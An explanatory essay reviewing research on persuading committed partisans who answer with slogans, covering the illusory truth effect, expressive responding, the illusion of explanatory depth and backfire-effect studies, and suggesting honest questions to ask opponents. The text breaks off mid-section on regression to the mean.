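# Arguing with People Who Use Slogans: What the Evidence Says About Persuading Committed Partisans

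## Slogans, committed partisans and what counts as a changed mind

Political persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe, want or do in politics by talking or writing to them. Political scientists and psychologists study it largely through experiments in which some people are given an argument and others are not. Committed partisans, who identify strongly with a party or cause, are hard to persuade (researchers identify them with survey questions before the experiment begins). Partisans who answer every objection with a slogan seem even harder to persuade. Whether argument can move them depends partly on what purpose the slogan serves in the conversation and partly on how we define a changed mind.

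### What a slogan does

A slogan is a short, repeatable phrase that states a position without giving the reasons for it, such as "Defund the police" or "Build the wall". An article on campaign language from the American journalism institute Poynter (2016) notes that the word comes from the Gaelic for a battle cry, and concludes that a slogan is a call to arms rather than a product of careful reasoning. *Argumentative Use of Slogans* (Hassan, 2024) takes nearly the opposite view of slogans from Egypt's 2011 uprising, arguing that treating them as arguments explains their role in social movements. The two views can be reconciled, because a slogan may well have an argument behind it that the listener doesn't hear.

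Glass (2025), in *Moderate versus extreme interpretations of political slogans*, surveyed 451 Americans about three progressive slogans. Of the 405 who knew "Defund the police" and chose one of the meanings offered, 63% took it to mean moving money from militarised policing to social services, and 37% took it to mean abolishing policing. Most people who agreed with the slogan chose the milder meaning, though a sizeable minority of them chose abolition. Among those who strongly disagreed, abolition was the most common reading. Two people may therefore have different policies in mind when they argue about the slogan, or even when they both support it. Glass also cites a 1970 study of Detroit by Aberbach and Walker, in which 39% of white residents, compared with 9% of black residents, thought "Black Power" meant black people having power over white people.

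Glass tested no conservative slogans, so the pattern may be stronger or weaker for slogans on the right. "Build the wall" also leaves out details, such as how long the wall should be and what should happen to people who have already crossed the border.

Slogans also show which side a speaker is on. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), a book on political indoctrination in Communist China, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton quoted the linguist Edward Sapir's point that saying someone talks like us amounts to saying he is one of us. A slogan can therefore work as a party cue, which is information about where a party or its leaders stand on a question. A voter who knows nothing about a trade bill learns which way her side leans when she hears her party's slogan attached to it.

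The third use of slogans is to close a discussion. Lifton called a slogan used this way a "thought-terminating cliché". He described how complicated human problems are reduced to "brief, highly reductive, definitive-sounding phrases, easily memorized and easily expressed", which become both the start and the finish of any analysis. His example was "bourgeois mentality", a phrase used in the Chinese programmes he studied to dismiss a person's wish for individual expression, or for balance in political judgment, without discussing whether the wish was reasonable.

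Lifton gave no test for where ordinary group talk ends and the thought-terminating cliché begins. He wrote that language of this kind exists to some degree in every group and that all systems of belief depend on it, though he thought it much more extreme in the places he was describing, where the authorities tried to control everything people heard and said. Without a test, people tend to find the clichés in what the other side says. Progressives hear one in "Taxation is theft" and conservatives hear one in "Tax the rich", while each side regards its own phrase as a plain statement of principle. Using the label can also cut thinking short. The Daily Omnivore's blog post *Thought-terminating Cliché* (2013) observes that someone who has applied it to a statement may feel excused from finding out whether the statement is true.

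It seems safer to apply the term "slogan" to how a speaker uses a phrase on a particular occasion. A speaker who says "Taxation is theft" and goes on to talk about property and consent has used the phrase to introduce an argument, but if she only repeats it when asked why, she has ended the discussion.

### Why repetition makes a phrase feel true

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In the usual experiment, participants read a list of statements, do something else for a while, and then rate the truth of a second list that mixes old statements with new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results were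 missing from the record, they estimated the average effect at 0.37, meaning that the gap between repeated and new statements was a little over a third of the typical spread of ratings.

The leading explanation is processing fluency, which is how easily a person takes in a statement. A statement is easier to take in the second time, and the reader mistakes that ease for a sign of truth. The size of the effect depends a good deal on what people do at the first reading. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.47 when participants simply read or heard the statements, but 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero, when they had to judge each statement's truth straight away. A crowd chanting at a rally is presumably closer to the first condition.

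Seeing a claim even once can make it seem truer to people on the opposing side. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) showed a set of claims to Americans who accepted climate science. After 15 minutes of unrelated tasks, participants rated the truth of old and new claims on a six-point scale. The single earlier exposure raised their ratings of climate-sceptic claims by roughly half a point, and the boost for claims they agreed with was not reliably larger. Motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome, might be expected to make partisans resist the other side's phrases. Participants did rate claims in line with climate science as truer overall, as motivated reasoning would predict. The samples contained too few sceptics to test whether repetition also makes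 claims in line with climate science seem truer to them.

Most slogans express opinions, and the evidence that repetition makes opinions seem truer is thinner. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, had 186 people sort statements by topic and later rate their truth on a seven-point scale. Repeated political opinions averaged 4.83 and new ones 4.71. In a similar experiment, where people first had to decide whether each statement was a fact or an opinion, repetition made no detectable difference to the political opinions. The experiments found at most small effects from one extra exposure, mostly to unfamiliar statements. Repetition plausibly makes a slogan seem truer, but these results cannot show how true it feels to someone who has heard it for ten years.

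Denying a slogan usually means repeating it. This is one reason for the worry about a backfire effect, in which a correction leaves people believing a false claim more strongly than they would have without it.

### Four things a changed mind can mean

"She changed her view" can mean at least four things. She may have changed her belief about a fact, such as whether a crime rate rose. She may have changed her attitude, which is how far she favours or opposes a policy, person or group. She may feel warmer or colder toward the other side. Or she may vote differently.

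Ray, an invented voter, strongly supports a right-wing party and answers most questions about crime with "Lock them up". He is sure that burglary in his county has doubled in five years. His neighbour shows him police figures that record a 10% fall. Ray asks where the figures come from and accepts that he was wrong. He still wants longer sentences for burglars because he thinks current ones are too short for the harm done. He likes the other party no better than before, and in November he votes as he always has.

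The neighbour has persuaded Ray completely on the first count and not at all on the other three. This evidence alone doesn't show that Ray is irrational. His support for longer sentences may never have rested on the burglary trend, in which case correcting the trend gives him little reason to drop it. A supporter of the left who learns that police shootings are rarer than she thought can likewise still want police reform. The neighbour can fairly be disappointed at having argued over a fact that Ray's support may not have depended on.

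A finding that "facts change minds", or that they do not, therefore means little until one knows which of the four outcomes the researchers measured. One study can correctly report a large change in voters' factual beliefs while another correctly reports a failure to change the same voters' votes.

### The opponent and the audience

An argument can change the mind of the opponent, the person one is arguing with, or of the audience, the people who hear or read the argument without taking part in it. John Stuart Mill (1859), in *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty*, thought that open debate had its good effect on the audience, the "calmer and more disinterested bystander", and not on the impassioned partisan. He also thought that free discussion often made sectarian feeling worse, because people reject a truth more violently when it comes from someone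 they regard as an opponent. Mill offered this as an observation about human nature, without measurements to support it.

The same idea guides public health advice in *How to respond to vocal vaccine deniers in public* (2016), which the World Health Organization's European office commissioned for spokespeople who face anti-vaccine campaigners in public. Its first rule is that the target is the general public, not the campaigner. Its second is to correct the content of a false claim (topic rebuttal) and also expose the technique behind it (technique rebuttal). Success means that listeners become better able to resist anti-vaccine claims, even if the campaigner doesn't change his mind.

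The first rule may not carry over to politics. WHO defines a vaccine denier as someone who is not open to changing their mind whatever the evidence, so the advice to give up on persuading deniers almost follows from the definition. It distinguishes them from refusers, who reject all vaccines but may still consider other arguments. A person who repeats a party's slogans could resemble either. WHO also limits its advice to public events and recordings that may reach the public, because a private talk depends on the two people's relationship. Someone who scores points in front of a crowd may lose the goodwill needed for a private conversation.

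### How an experiment measures persuasion

Asking people whether an argument persuaded them is a poor method, because they may not know or may say yes to be polite. The standard approach is a randomised experiment. Researchers record everyone's views, then randomly assign each person to a treatment group, which receives the argument, or a control group, which receives nothing or something irrelevant. Afterwards they ask the same questions again.

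Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, stubbornness and everything else, so a later difference between them is evidence that the argument had an effect. The control group is needed because scores can change without the argument. News breaks between the two surveys, and people answer carelessly. Extreme scores also tend to be less extreme at a second measurement simply because of noise, an effect called regression toward the mean. This is especially a problem for studies of committed partisans, which often select people for their extreme scores.

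Some experiments use each person as their own control. Jiang and colleagues did this by first showing different participants different halves of the list, so every claim was repeated for some people and new to others.

Suppose 400 committed supporters of a left-wing party rate their support for rent control from 0 to 100. Half of them read an argument against it, and the other half read an article about bird migration.

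| Group | Average before | Average after | Change | Scoring above 50 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument (200 people) | 80 | 74 | −6 | 178 (89%) |
| Bird migration (200 people) | 80 | 79 | −1 | 186 (93%) |

The readers of the argument dropped by 6 points, but 1 of those points would probably have gone anyway. The effect of the argument is the difference between the two changes:

(74 − 80) − (79 − 80) = −5 points.

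Expressing this effect in percentage points requires counting people. If a score above 50 means support, 93% of the control group and 89% of the treatment group support rent control afterwards, a difference of 4 percentage points. Some researchers instead call each point on a 0–100 scale a percentage point, which makes the effect 5 percentage points. The two figures are close here by coincidence. If everyone had started at 95 and dropped to 90, the average score would have fallen 5 points without anyone changing sides.

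A standardised effect, which researchers write as *d* or, with a small adjustment for sample size, *g*, divides the difference by the spread of scores. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a person's score from the average. If that is 20 points in this sample, then

*d* = 5 / 20 = 0.25.

If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.25 means that a randomly chosen reader of the argument would show less support than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 57 times in 100. With no effect, the figure would be 50.

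Dividing by the spread allows comparison between studies that used different scales, but it can also make an effect look larger. Committed partisans often bunch together at one end of a scale, which reduces the spread. If the standard deviation were 10 instead of 20, the same 5 points would yield a *d* of 0.5, although nobody had moved any further. The choice of divisor matters too. Riesthuis and Woods calculated that a shift of 0.2 on their seven-point scale equalled 0.21 in a version of *d* that divides by the spread of within-person differences. Comparing that figure directly with an ordinary *d* could mislead a reader.

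An estimate from 400 people is also uncertain. If we compare only the scores afterwards, the plausible range around the 5-point estimate is about 1 to 9 points, so a second study could easily find half the effect or nearly double it.

A score taken minutes after reading also does not show whether the effect lasts. To test that, researchers ask both groups the same questions again days or months later. If the gap between the groups has shrunk from 5 points to 2, 40% of the effect has survived. The comparison is less reliable when many people do not reply, because they may be the ones who found the argument irritating.

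## Finding out what a slogan user believes and whether they will listen

A woman who says "Crime is out of control" may believe that crime has risen. She may instead be showing support for the party that talks most about crime, without meaning the claim literally. Or she may mean that the courts treat victims unfairly, a value judgment that crime figures alone cannot refute. Showing her the crime rate makes sense mainly in the first case, so it helps to find out what she means before arguing.

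Asking slogan users what they believe is more reliable than guessing. The science magazine Nautilus describes research in which people predicted their political opponents' beliefs badly, and Glass's survey on "Defund the police" found that even people who agreed with the slogan disagreed about what it meant.

### Paying partisans to be accurate

Political scientists call the cheering expressive responding, which means professing a belief you don't sincerely hold to support your own side or show hostility to the other. To detect it, researchers give some people a reason to answer accurately, such as a payment, and see whether their answers change. A payment contains no information about the economy, so someone who answers differently because of it either knew better already or had not been trying very hard.

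Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, ran two national surveys of Americans on this principle. In the weeks before the 2004 election, 618 people completed the first, and 1,511 completed the second in spring 2008. Each survey had five questions on topics such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of Americans without health insurance. Randomly chosen participants earned $1 in 2004 or $2 in 2008 for every correct answer.

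The researchers then sorted the wrong answers by which party they flattered. George W. Bush, a Republican, was president, so a Republican who put unemployment too low had made a congenial error, and a Democrat who put it too low had made an uncongenial one. Partisan bias was the percentage of congenial errors minus the percentage of uncongenial errors:

Unpaid: 39.6 − 28.1 = 11.5 percentage points.

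Paid: 34.8 − 28.7 = 6.1 percentage points.

Money removed almost half the bias, mainly because partisans got more answers right. In 2008 another group was not paid but saw an on-screen message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important. Their bias was 3.4 points, about the same as the 3.8 in the group paid $2 a question, compared with 9.9 among people who received neither. Given the sample size, though, the message's true effect could plausibly be close to zero or twice as large as estimated.

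When the questions mentioned President Bush by name, money and the request seemed to have about half as much effect, though this difference could easily be chance. Neither money nor the request made any difference to people who knew least about politics. Among unpaid participants, the bias was largest in those who knew the most. This fits the idea that well-informed partisans sometimes know the right answer but prefer not to give it. Someone who wants an opponent's honest estimate of unemployment should probably ask for it plainly and not mention the president by name.

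If researchers pay only for correct answers, a person who has no idea will still guess, and she may guess in her party's favour. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, therefore also paid some participants for saying "don't know". Suppose a correct answer earns $1 and "don't know" earns 30 cents. A Democrat who thinks her party's favoured answer has a one-in-five chance of being right can expect 20 cents from it, so she loses 10 cents on average by choosing it over "don't know". If she takes the 30 cents, she didn't firmly believe the answer she would have given for free. Payments for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans by roughly 60%, and adding payments for "don't know" brought the reduction to about 80%. Bullock and colleagues concluded that Americans know little about politics but often recognise that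 they don't know.

Much of what looks like false belief may therefore be guesswork. The review article *Partisan Bias in Surveys* notes that political scientists widely accept that people make up many survey answers on the spot. Someone may produce a slogan in the same way when she has to talk about a subject she has hardly considered.

### The inauguration photographs

Economic statistics are hard to remember, so a wrong answer about them can be honest. In *This is what Trump voters said*, Schaffner and Luks (2017) used a question that hardly anyone could get wrong by accident. Within days of Donald Trump's press secretary claiming that Trump's inauguration drew the largest audience ever, they surveyed 1,388 American adults, using a photograph of Trump's crowd and one of Barack Obama's visibly larger crowd in 2009.

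Half the participants had to say which photograph came from which inauguration. Trump voters got this wrong 41% of the time, compared with 8% of Clinton voters and 21% of non-voters. Many of them may have guessed. The other half only had to say which photograph showed more people, and 15% of Trump voters chose the one with the smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of non-voters.

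Poor eyesight or carelessness can't easily explain that difference, because either should have affected Clinton voters too. Some Trump voters presumably recognised the photographs and gave the answer that favoured their side. But they were about one in seven, so the study is poor evidence that Trump voters in general say things they don't believe.

Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the study more than two years after the inauguration, partly because the original researchers had not registered their plans in advance. They found the same pattern, but it was smaller. Both studies cover one politician's supporters and one dispute, and they don't estimate how often people on the left would do the same for one of their own leaders.

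Later research has also found partisan claims that look sincere. Fahey, in *Expressive Responding and Partisan Misperceptions*, studied false claims about elections and public health. Trying to get more accurate answers did not reduce support for them and sometimes increased it, so he concluded that people believed the claims. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports a study suggesting that the parties' different views of the economy after the 2024 election may also have been sincere.

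These results don't contradict the earlier ones, since people may be cheering for their side when they talk about a crowd but sincere when they say an election was stolen. But they make it risky to assume that an opponent is only cheering. Telling someone "you don't really believe that" is rude and will often be wrong. An arguer can learn more by asking opponents for their best estimate and how sure they are of it.

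### Asking how a policy would work

Popular advice is to ask a slogan user how her policy would work. This advice rests on the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works better than they do. Psychologists first demonstrated the illusion with everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People rated their understanding, tried to write a step-by-step explanation of how each device worked, and then rated their understanding lower.

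In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Fernbach and colleagues applied the method to policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions and merit pay for teachers. Participants rated how strongly they favoured or opposed a policy and how well they understood it. After explaining how the policy would produce its effects, they rated their understanding lower and gave more moderate opinions. In a second experiment, people who instead listed reasons for their position did not become more moderate. In a third, participants received a small bonus that they could donate to a group campaigning on the issue. People with strong views were less willing to donate if they had explained the mechanism than if they had listed reasons.

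Asking slogan users how a policy would work seemed more useful than asking why they support it. They can give reasons by repeating what their side says, but when asked to explain the mechanism, they may discover that they don't have one.

In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) tried to reproduce the results. They ran the second experiment twice and the third once, with more than 300 people each time, and registered their plans before collecting data. Participants again rated their understanding lower after explaining a policy. But their positions became no more moderate than those of people who had listed reasons, and their donations showed no reliable change.

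So the illusion has held up but the moderation has not, at least for written explanations in an online survey. Somebody who supports a carbon tax because she wants polluters to pay can find out that she doesn't know how customs officers would tax imported steel and still want polluters to pay, just as Ray could accept the burglary figures and still want longer sentences.

"How would that work?" remains a good question for finding out what someone thinks. If a supporter of "Build the wall" describes a barrier along a few busy stretches of border, his opponent can drop her prepared objection to a wall across the whole desert. It is fair for her to explain how her own policy would work too, since the experiments give no reason to think the illusion affects only the other side.

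### Defending answers they had not given

An unusual experiment made most of its participants more moderate within minutes. In *Depolarizing American Voters*, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues approached people at the first 2016 debate between Trump and Hillary Clinton and on the streets of New York. The 136 participants compared the two candidates on a range of personality traits, and most clearly favoured one of them. The experimenters secretly moved most of the answers toward the middle of the scale, handed the survey back and asked people to explain their answers.

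Participants noticed and corrected only a few of the changes. Nearly all (94%) accepted the altered answers as their own and gave reasons for a neutral position they had not taken. In an online version with 498 people, the rates were nearly identical among Clinton and Trump supporters.

People may partly exaggerate when they rate a candidate strongly, and may be able to find reasons for a milder view when they think they already hold it. Or the participants may have trusted the sheet of paper more than their memory of some quick ratings. The experiment measured how people judged the candidates' characters, so it isn't evidence that anyone voted differently. It would be rash to expect the same response when the subject is a person's views on abortion, which she may have been defending for decades.

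Nobody should use this as a way of arguing, because it works only if the other person believes a lie about what she said. Researchers can tell participants the truth after a study, but a man who misquotes a friend to win an argument doesn't have that excuse. If she notices, she will have good reason to distrust his next question. The trick is also useless for finding out what she believes, because she is defending answers he made up.

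An honest version is to remember the moderate things an opponent has actually said and ask how they fit with the slogan. A man who shouts "Abolish the police" may have mentioned ten minutes earlier that he was glad the police came when someone broke into his car. The experiment didn't test whether asking him about this would soften his view.

### What the comparison in a slogan leaves out

Some slogans work by putting something into a category that people already hate. The essayist Scott Alexander named this the noncentral fallacy in a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong. The speaker uses a word whose typical example provokes a strong reaction, and invites the listener to react the same way to a case that lacks some of the features that make the typical example bad.

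"Taxation is theft" is one of his examples. If theft means taking people's money without their consent, taxation arguably qualifies. But in a typical theft, a burglar takes someone's jewellery for himself and gives nothing in return. The victim has no say, and the neighbours worry that they will be next. Taxes pay for roads and courts, and are set by a legislature that taxpayers help to elect. The slogan leaves out the question the two sides disagree about, which is whether these differences are enough to justify taxation.

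An example more often heard on the left is "Capital punishment is murder". Like a murder, an execution is a deliberate killing. But the typical murder victim has committed no crime, and the typical murder does not follow a trial.

With both slogans, one can ask what makes the typical case wrong and whether this case shares that feature. A libertarian may answer that theft is wrong because the owner didn't consent, and that a majority of voters cannot consent for her. This is a serious position, and anyone who dismissed her slogan as a fallacy would have missed it. She can then say whether she objects equally to taxes that pay for the police. Someone else may answer that he has nothing against taxes but thinks the government wastes the money. In that case "theft" was an exaggeration, and the discussion should be about the budget.

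A similar test for the death penalty slogan is to ask whether execution would still be wrong if the prisoner were certainly guilty. An opponent who says yes probably believes the state should never kill a prisoner. If she hesitates, her objection may depend on a factual belief about how often courts convict innocent people, which evidence could change.

This section uses Alexander's idea to choose a question to ask. Telling an opponent that she has committed the noncentral fallacy is a different use of the idea, with its own risks.

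### How open opponents are

People may not bother to ask any of this if they expect to be ignored. André Mata of the University of Lisbon and colleagues (2026) tested whether that expectation is accurate in four studies with 1,320 participants in Portugal and Sweden. In the first two, with 198 and 402 people, participants rated their own willingness to listen to contrary opinions (Petrova, 2026, *Voters vastly underestimate the open-mindedness of their political rivals*). The researchers compared such ratings with what people assumed about others. Participants underrated other people's openness, and the error was largest for supporters of parties they disliked, according to RexMolón's *Los votantes subestiman la apertura mental de sus rivales políticos*. People who learned that opponents were more open than they had assumed became more willing to talk to them.

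The comparison has a weakness, because it relies on opponents' own ratings of their openness, and few people describe themselves as closed-minded. If a party's supporters rate their own openness at 70 out of 100 and their rivals guess 40, the true figure could be 55, which would make both groups equally wrong.

Self-ratings do, however, help to tell a more open person from a less open one. *Why Won't You Listen to Me?* introduced an 18-item questionnaire on receptiveness to opposing views. People who scored higher chose to take in proportionally more material from senators of the other party, and they judged arguments on both sides more impartially. The ratings can separate people in this way even if everyone overrates their own openness a little, but that possibility leaves the average level of openness uncertain.

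It seems reasonable to treat an opponent as somewhat more willing to listen than she appears, without expecting her to change her mind. Mata and colleagues found a greater willingness to talk, which falls well short of a change in attitude. However, *Unnecessarily divided* (2026) reports that civil conversations reduce disagreement more than people expect. Whether listening well makes an opponent easier to persuade is a separate question.

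The setting may also hide some of her doubts. In *People consistently overestimate the social backlash of changing their political beliefs*, Dolan (2026) describes research in which people expected their own side to judge them more harshly for changing their minds than it would, so they tended to hide the change. A slogan she repeats among allies is therefore weak evidence of what she would say in private.

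### Questions to ask

Asking a slogan user for the other side's reasons is one way to test openness without relying on self-description. Brand (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, asked 1,200 people in the UK, drawn from both sides of three disputed topics, for reasons for and against their own position. People on the opposing side then rated the reasons. A participant passed if opponents agreed with her version of their argument at least as much as with arguments from their own side. In conversation, the person asking usually belongs to the other side and can judge whether he recognises his own view in the answer.

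The questions below draw on this research, though nobody has tested them as a set. They work better spread over a conversation, because asking them all in a row would feel like an interrogation.

| Question | One possible answer | Another possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| "What would you like the government to do?" | A particular policy. Discuss that policy and forget the slogan's other meanings. | Only the slogan again. She may be showing which side she is on, or may not have thought about the details. |
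| "What's your best estimate of the figure, and how sure are you?" | A figure that fits the slogan, given with confidence. This is probably a factual belief. | A milder figure, or "I don't know". The slogan overstated what she believes. |
| "How would that work?" | A series of steps. There is now something specific to agree or disagree with. | A gap in the middle. She may become less sure that she understands the policy, but will probably support it as much as before. |
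| "If that figure turned out to be wrong, would you still want this?" | Yes. Her view rests on a value or on some other fact, so correcting the figure will probably not change it. | No. Evidence about the figure is worth looking at together. |
| "What makes this as bad as an ordinary theft?" | A shared feature, such as the lack of consent. That feature is the real subject. | "Well, not literally theft." Ask what she does object to. |
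| "What's the best reason someone might have for disagreeing with you?" | A reason that the other side would accept as its own. She has listened to it at least once. | A caricature. She may never have heard the better version, or may not want to give it. |

An opponent who responds to every one of these with the same phrase has probably decided not to have the discussion, though she may answer differently in private or on another day. If other people are listening, it may still be worth continuing for their sake.

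## The risk that a correction strengthens the false belief

If those questions show that a slogan user sincerely believes something false, the natural next step is to correct her. The backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the false belief, has not held up well as a general rule in later studies, which used much larger samples than the well-known research that seemed to warn of it. Neither has attitude polarisation, in which people on opposite sides move further apart when they read the same evidence.

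### Mixed evidence about the death penalty

The classic demonstration of polarisation comes from three psychologists, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), who gave students a mix of apparent research, some suggesting that the death penalty deters crime and some suggesting the opposite. As Guess and Coppock (2018) recount in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty reported holding their original views more strongly afterwards.

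Lord and colleagues explained this by biased assimilation, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's view and discount evidence that doesn't. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty reads a study which found that murders fell in states that introduced it, and she accepts the result. She then reads a study that found the opposite and notices that it compared only ten pairs of states. She counts the first study as good evidence for her view and the second as poor evidence against it, so she feels more confident than before.

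The weak point was that the students themselves reported how their views had changed. A student who has just spent ten minutes criticising a study may well say she is more convinced, even if she would give the same rating as before. *Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024) notes that later researchers who measured people's actual attitudes failed to reproduce the polarisation.

Guess and Coppock ran a new version of the study with materials adapted from the original. They chose 686 people with clear views on the death penalty (the number comes from a later list of *Errata*, which left the conclusions unchanged). Each person read two invented research reports, each presenting evidence that the death penalty deters crime, evidence that it does not, or inconclusive evidence. Compared with reading two reports against deterrence, reading two in favour raised belief in deterrence by about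 one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Support for the death penalty rose by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents.

They also estimated the effect of the original situation, in which people read one report on each side. Supporters and opponents who read this pair both believed in deterrence about 0.3 points more than those who read two inconclusive reports. By this estimate, the reports did not polarise the two groups, because both moved in the same direction.

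Biased assimilation may still be real, since a person can judge evidence unfairly and yet move a little toward it. Velez and Liu found that people rated arguments against their own position as weaker and spent more effort criticising them, but their positions did not harden.

### Two backfires in five experiments

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) gave the backfire effect its name. In the paper's first experiment, in autumn 2005, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news article about a campaign speech in which President Bush defended the Iraq war and spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students, chosen at random, read a version with a correction, which described the Duelfer Report's finding that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and no active programme to make them just before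 the invasion.

Everyone then rated their agreement with a statement that Iraq had possessed such weapons, but that Saddam had hidden or destroyed them before American forces arrived. Among conservatives, 32% of those who had not read the correction agreed with the statement, compared with 64% of those who had. Among everyone else, the figures were 22% and 13%.

There were only 33 conservatives in the two groups together. If about four of those who read the correction had answered differently, the gap would have disappeared. On the percentages alone, the plausible range for the increase runs from roughly zero to 65 percentage points. Nyhan and Reifler's own analysis, which used the full five-point scale, did find a statistically significant increase among conservatives. They estimated the correction's effect on a person as

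*b*₁ + *b*₃ × ideology,

where ideology runs from −3 (very liberal) to 3 (very conservative). A backfire among conservatives means that this sum is above zero for people with positive scores. The formula assumes that the effect changes by the same amount with every step to the right, so the answers of the many liberals help to determine the estimate for the few conservatives.

The statement also made more than one claim, including that Saddam had hidden the weapons. A conservative who learned that investigators had found none could take this as a sign that he had hidden them.

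Nyhan and Reifler ran four more experiments in spring 2006, with 197 students. They describe the last experiment in the table only in a footnote.

| Claim | Group expected to resist the correction | What happened in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (2005) | Conservatives | Backfire: 32% agreed without the correction, 64% with it |
| The same claim, with a simpler question (2006) | Conservatives | The correction reduced belief |
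| Bush's tax cuts increased government revenue | Conservatives | Backfire: 36% agreed without the correction, 67% with it |
| Bush banned stem cell research | Liberals | No detectable effect |
| The US fought in Afghanistan for a gas pipeline | Liberals, presumably | No detectable effect |

The tax result is harder to attribute to chance because it involved 60 conservatives. But supporters of the tax cuts could answer the correction, which was that tax revenue had fallen sharply after the 2001 cuts and had not recovered by 2004. They could argue that revenue would have fallen even further without the cuts.

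This sort of reply is central to Nyhan and Reifler's explanation. They suggest that people who read something unwelcome think of arguments against it, and if they think of enough, they end up with more reasons for their old belief than before. They didn't record what participants were thinking, so this remained a conjecture. They did test whether conservatives were simply rejecting a hostile newspaper, by attributing the 2006 articles to either the New York Times or Fox News, and found that the source made no detectable difference.

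Both backfires occurred among conservatives, but Nyhan and Reifler tested fewer claims that appeal to liberals. They warned that their results could not show whether the two sides react differently. One claim on the left that could be tested is that Russia tampered with vote tallies in 2016. It is unsupported, but 66% of Democrats endorsed it in a 2018 poll, compared with 18% of Republicans.

### Larger tests

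The political scientists Tom Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the backfire effect in more than 10,000 people. In five experiments covering 52 issues, they showed participants misleading statements by politicians of both parties, with or without a correction. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections produced a statistically significant move toward the facts on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. On the other issues the researchers couldn't detect an improvement, which is less worrying than a backfire would be.

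Poynter reported in 2016 that an early version of Wood and Porter's work had found one backfire among 36 topics, on Iraqi weapons. After testing all 52 issues, they concluded that no correction they tested could trigger the effect. The early exception suggests that the 2005 result may have depended on something peculiar to that topic or to how the researchers asked about it.

The two pairs of researchers then ran a joint study in which they corrected a statement by Donald Trump about crime (Nyhan, 2021, *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*). The correction reduced false beliefs about crime whichever presidential candidate the participants supported.

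Guess and Coppock tested political attitudes as well as beliefs. In June 2016, soon after a mass shooting in Orlando, they showed a national sample of 2,122 Americans graphs from an invented study about gun laws. Among people who favoured stricter laws, evidence that such laws don't work lowered support from 93% to about 85%. Opponents who saw evidence in favour of the laws did not become more opposed, but their support barely rose.

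In another experiment, participants watched two videos about the minimum wage. Supporters of a higher wage who saw two videos against it named a figure about $1.70 an hour lower than supporters who saw one video on each side. Opponents who saw two videos in favour named a figure about 60 cents higher, although this estimate was less certain. Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 main estimates were in the direction of the evidence.

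An average can hide people who moved away from an argument. If 80 out of 100 people move two points toward it and 20 move one point away, the average still moves 1.4 points toward it. Guess and Coppock acknowledged that their method could detect backlash but never completely rule it out. They also compared people by party, ideology, how extreme their attitudes were and how much they cared about the issue, and found no backlash in any group. If some participants did move away from the argument, they were not concentrated in the groups where the theory predicts backlash.

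### Vaccines and myths people have not heard

Health researchers also reported backfires. Wittenberg and Berinsky (2020), in *Misinformation and Its Correction*, review several studies in which people already hesitant about vaccines became less willing to have one after reading corrections of vaccine myths. One of these was Nyhan and Reifler's 2015 study of the flu vaccine. Velez and Liu report that Haglin repeated it directly in 2017 and found no backfire.

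These studies measured what people intended to do. A drop in willingness would be a serious problem for a health campaign, but it would not by itself show that the correction had strengthened belief in the myth.

The illusory truth effect is another supposed cause of backfire, because repetition can make a claim seem truer and a denial usually repeats the claim. Even people with no political stake in the claim could then believe it more after a correction, because they forget the denial and remember the myth. Psychologists call this a familiarity backfire effect.

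The most commonly cited evidence for this risk is an unpublished 2007 study of a leaflet that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Wittenberg and Berinsky report that readers could tell the two apart immediately afterwards, but after a short break they mistook myths for facts more often than facts for myths. These errors are a reason to write leaflets differently, but they don't show that the leaflet made readers believe the myths more, since people who never saw it may have believed them too.

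The risk should be greatest when people first hear of a myth through its correction. Three experiments with 1,156 people in total tested this with invented news reports. In one report, a football club denied that its star player was missing a match because of a failed drug test, although nothing earlier in the report had suggested that he had failed one. Readers of such denials did not rely on the false explanation more than people who had read no explanation, either straight away or a week later. The third experiment used denials chosen to arouse suspicion, and these did backfire when people answered in their own words, but not when they used rating scales.

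An unprompted denial may be a special case. If a politician whom nobody has accused of anything announces that he did not take a bribe, listeners may reasonably wonder why he brought it up. Their suspicion comes from an inference about his motives and has little to do with how familiar the words sound.

### How unreliable answers can look like backfire

Some apparent backfires are only regression toward the mean, which is stronger when people answer a question less consistently. The correlation between people's first and second answers, *r*, measures the question's reliability. It is 1 if people keep exactly the same positions relative to one another, and 0 if their first answers don't help predict their second.

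If the group's average and spread stay the same, the movement back toward the average is easy to predict:

expected second score = mean + *r* × (first score − mean).

Suppose the average belief in a myth is 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and *r* is 0.6. For people who first answered 2, the formula gives

6 + 0.6 × (2 − 6) = 3.6.

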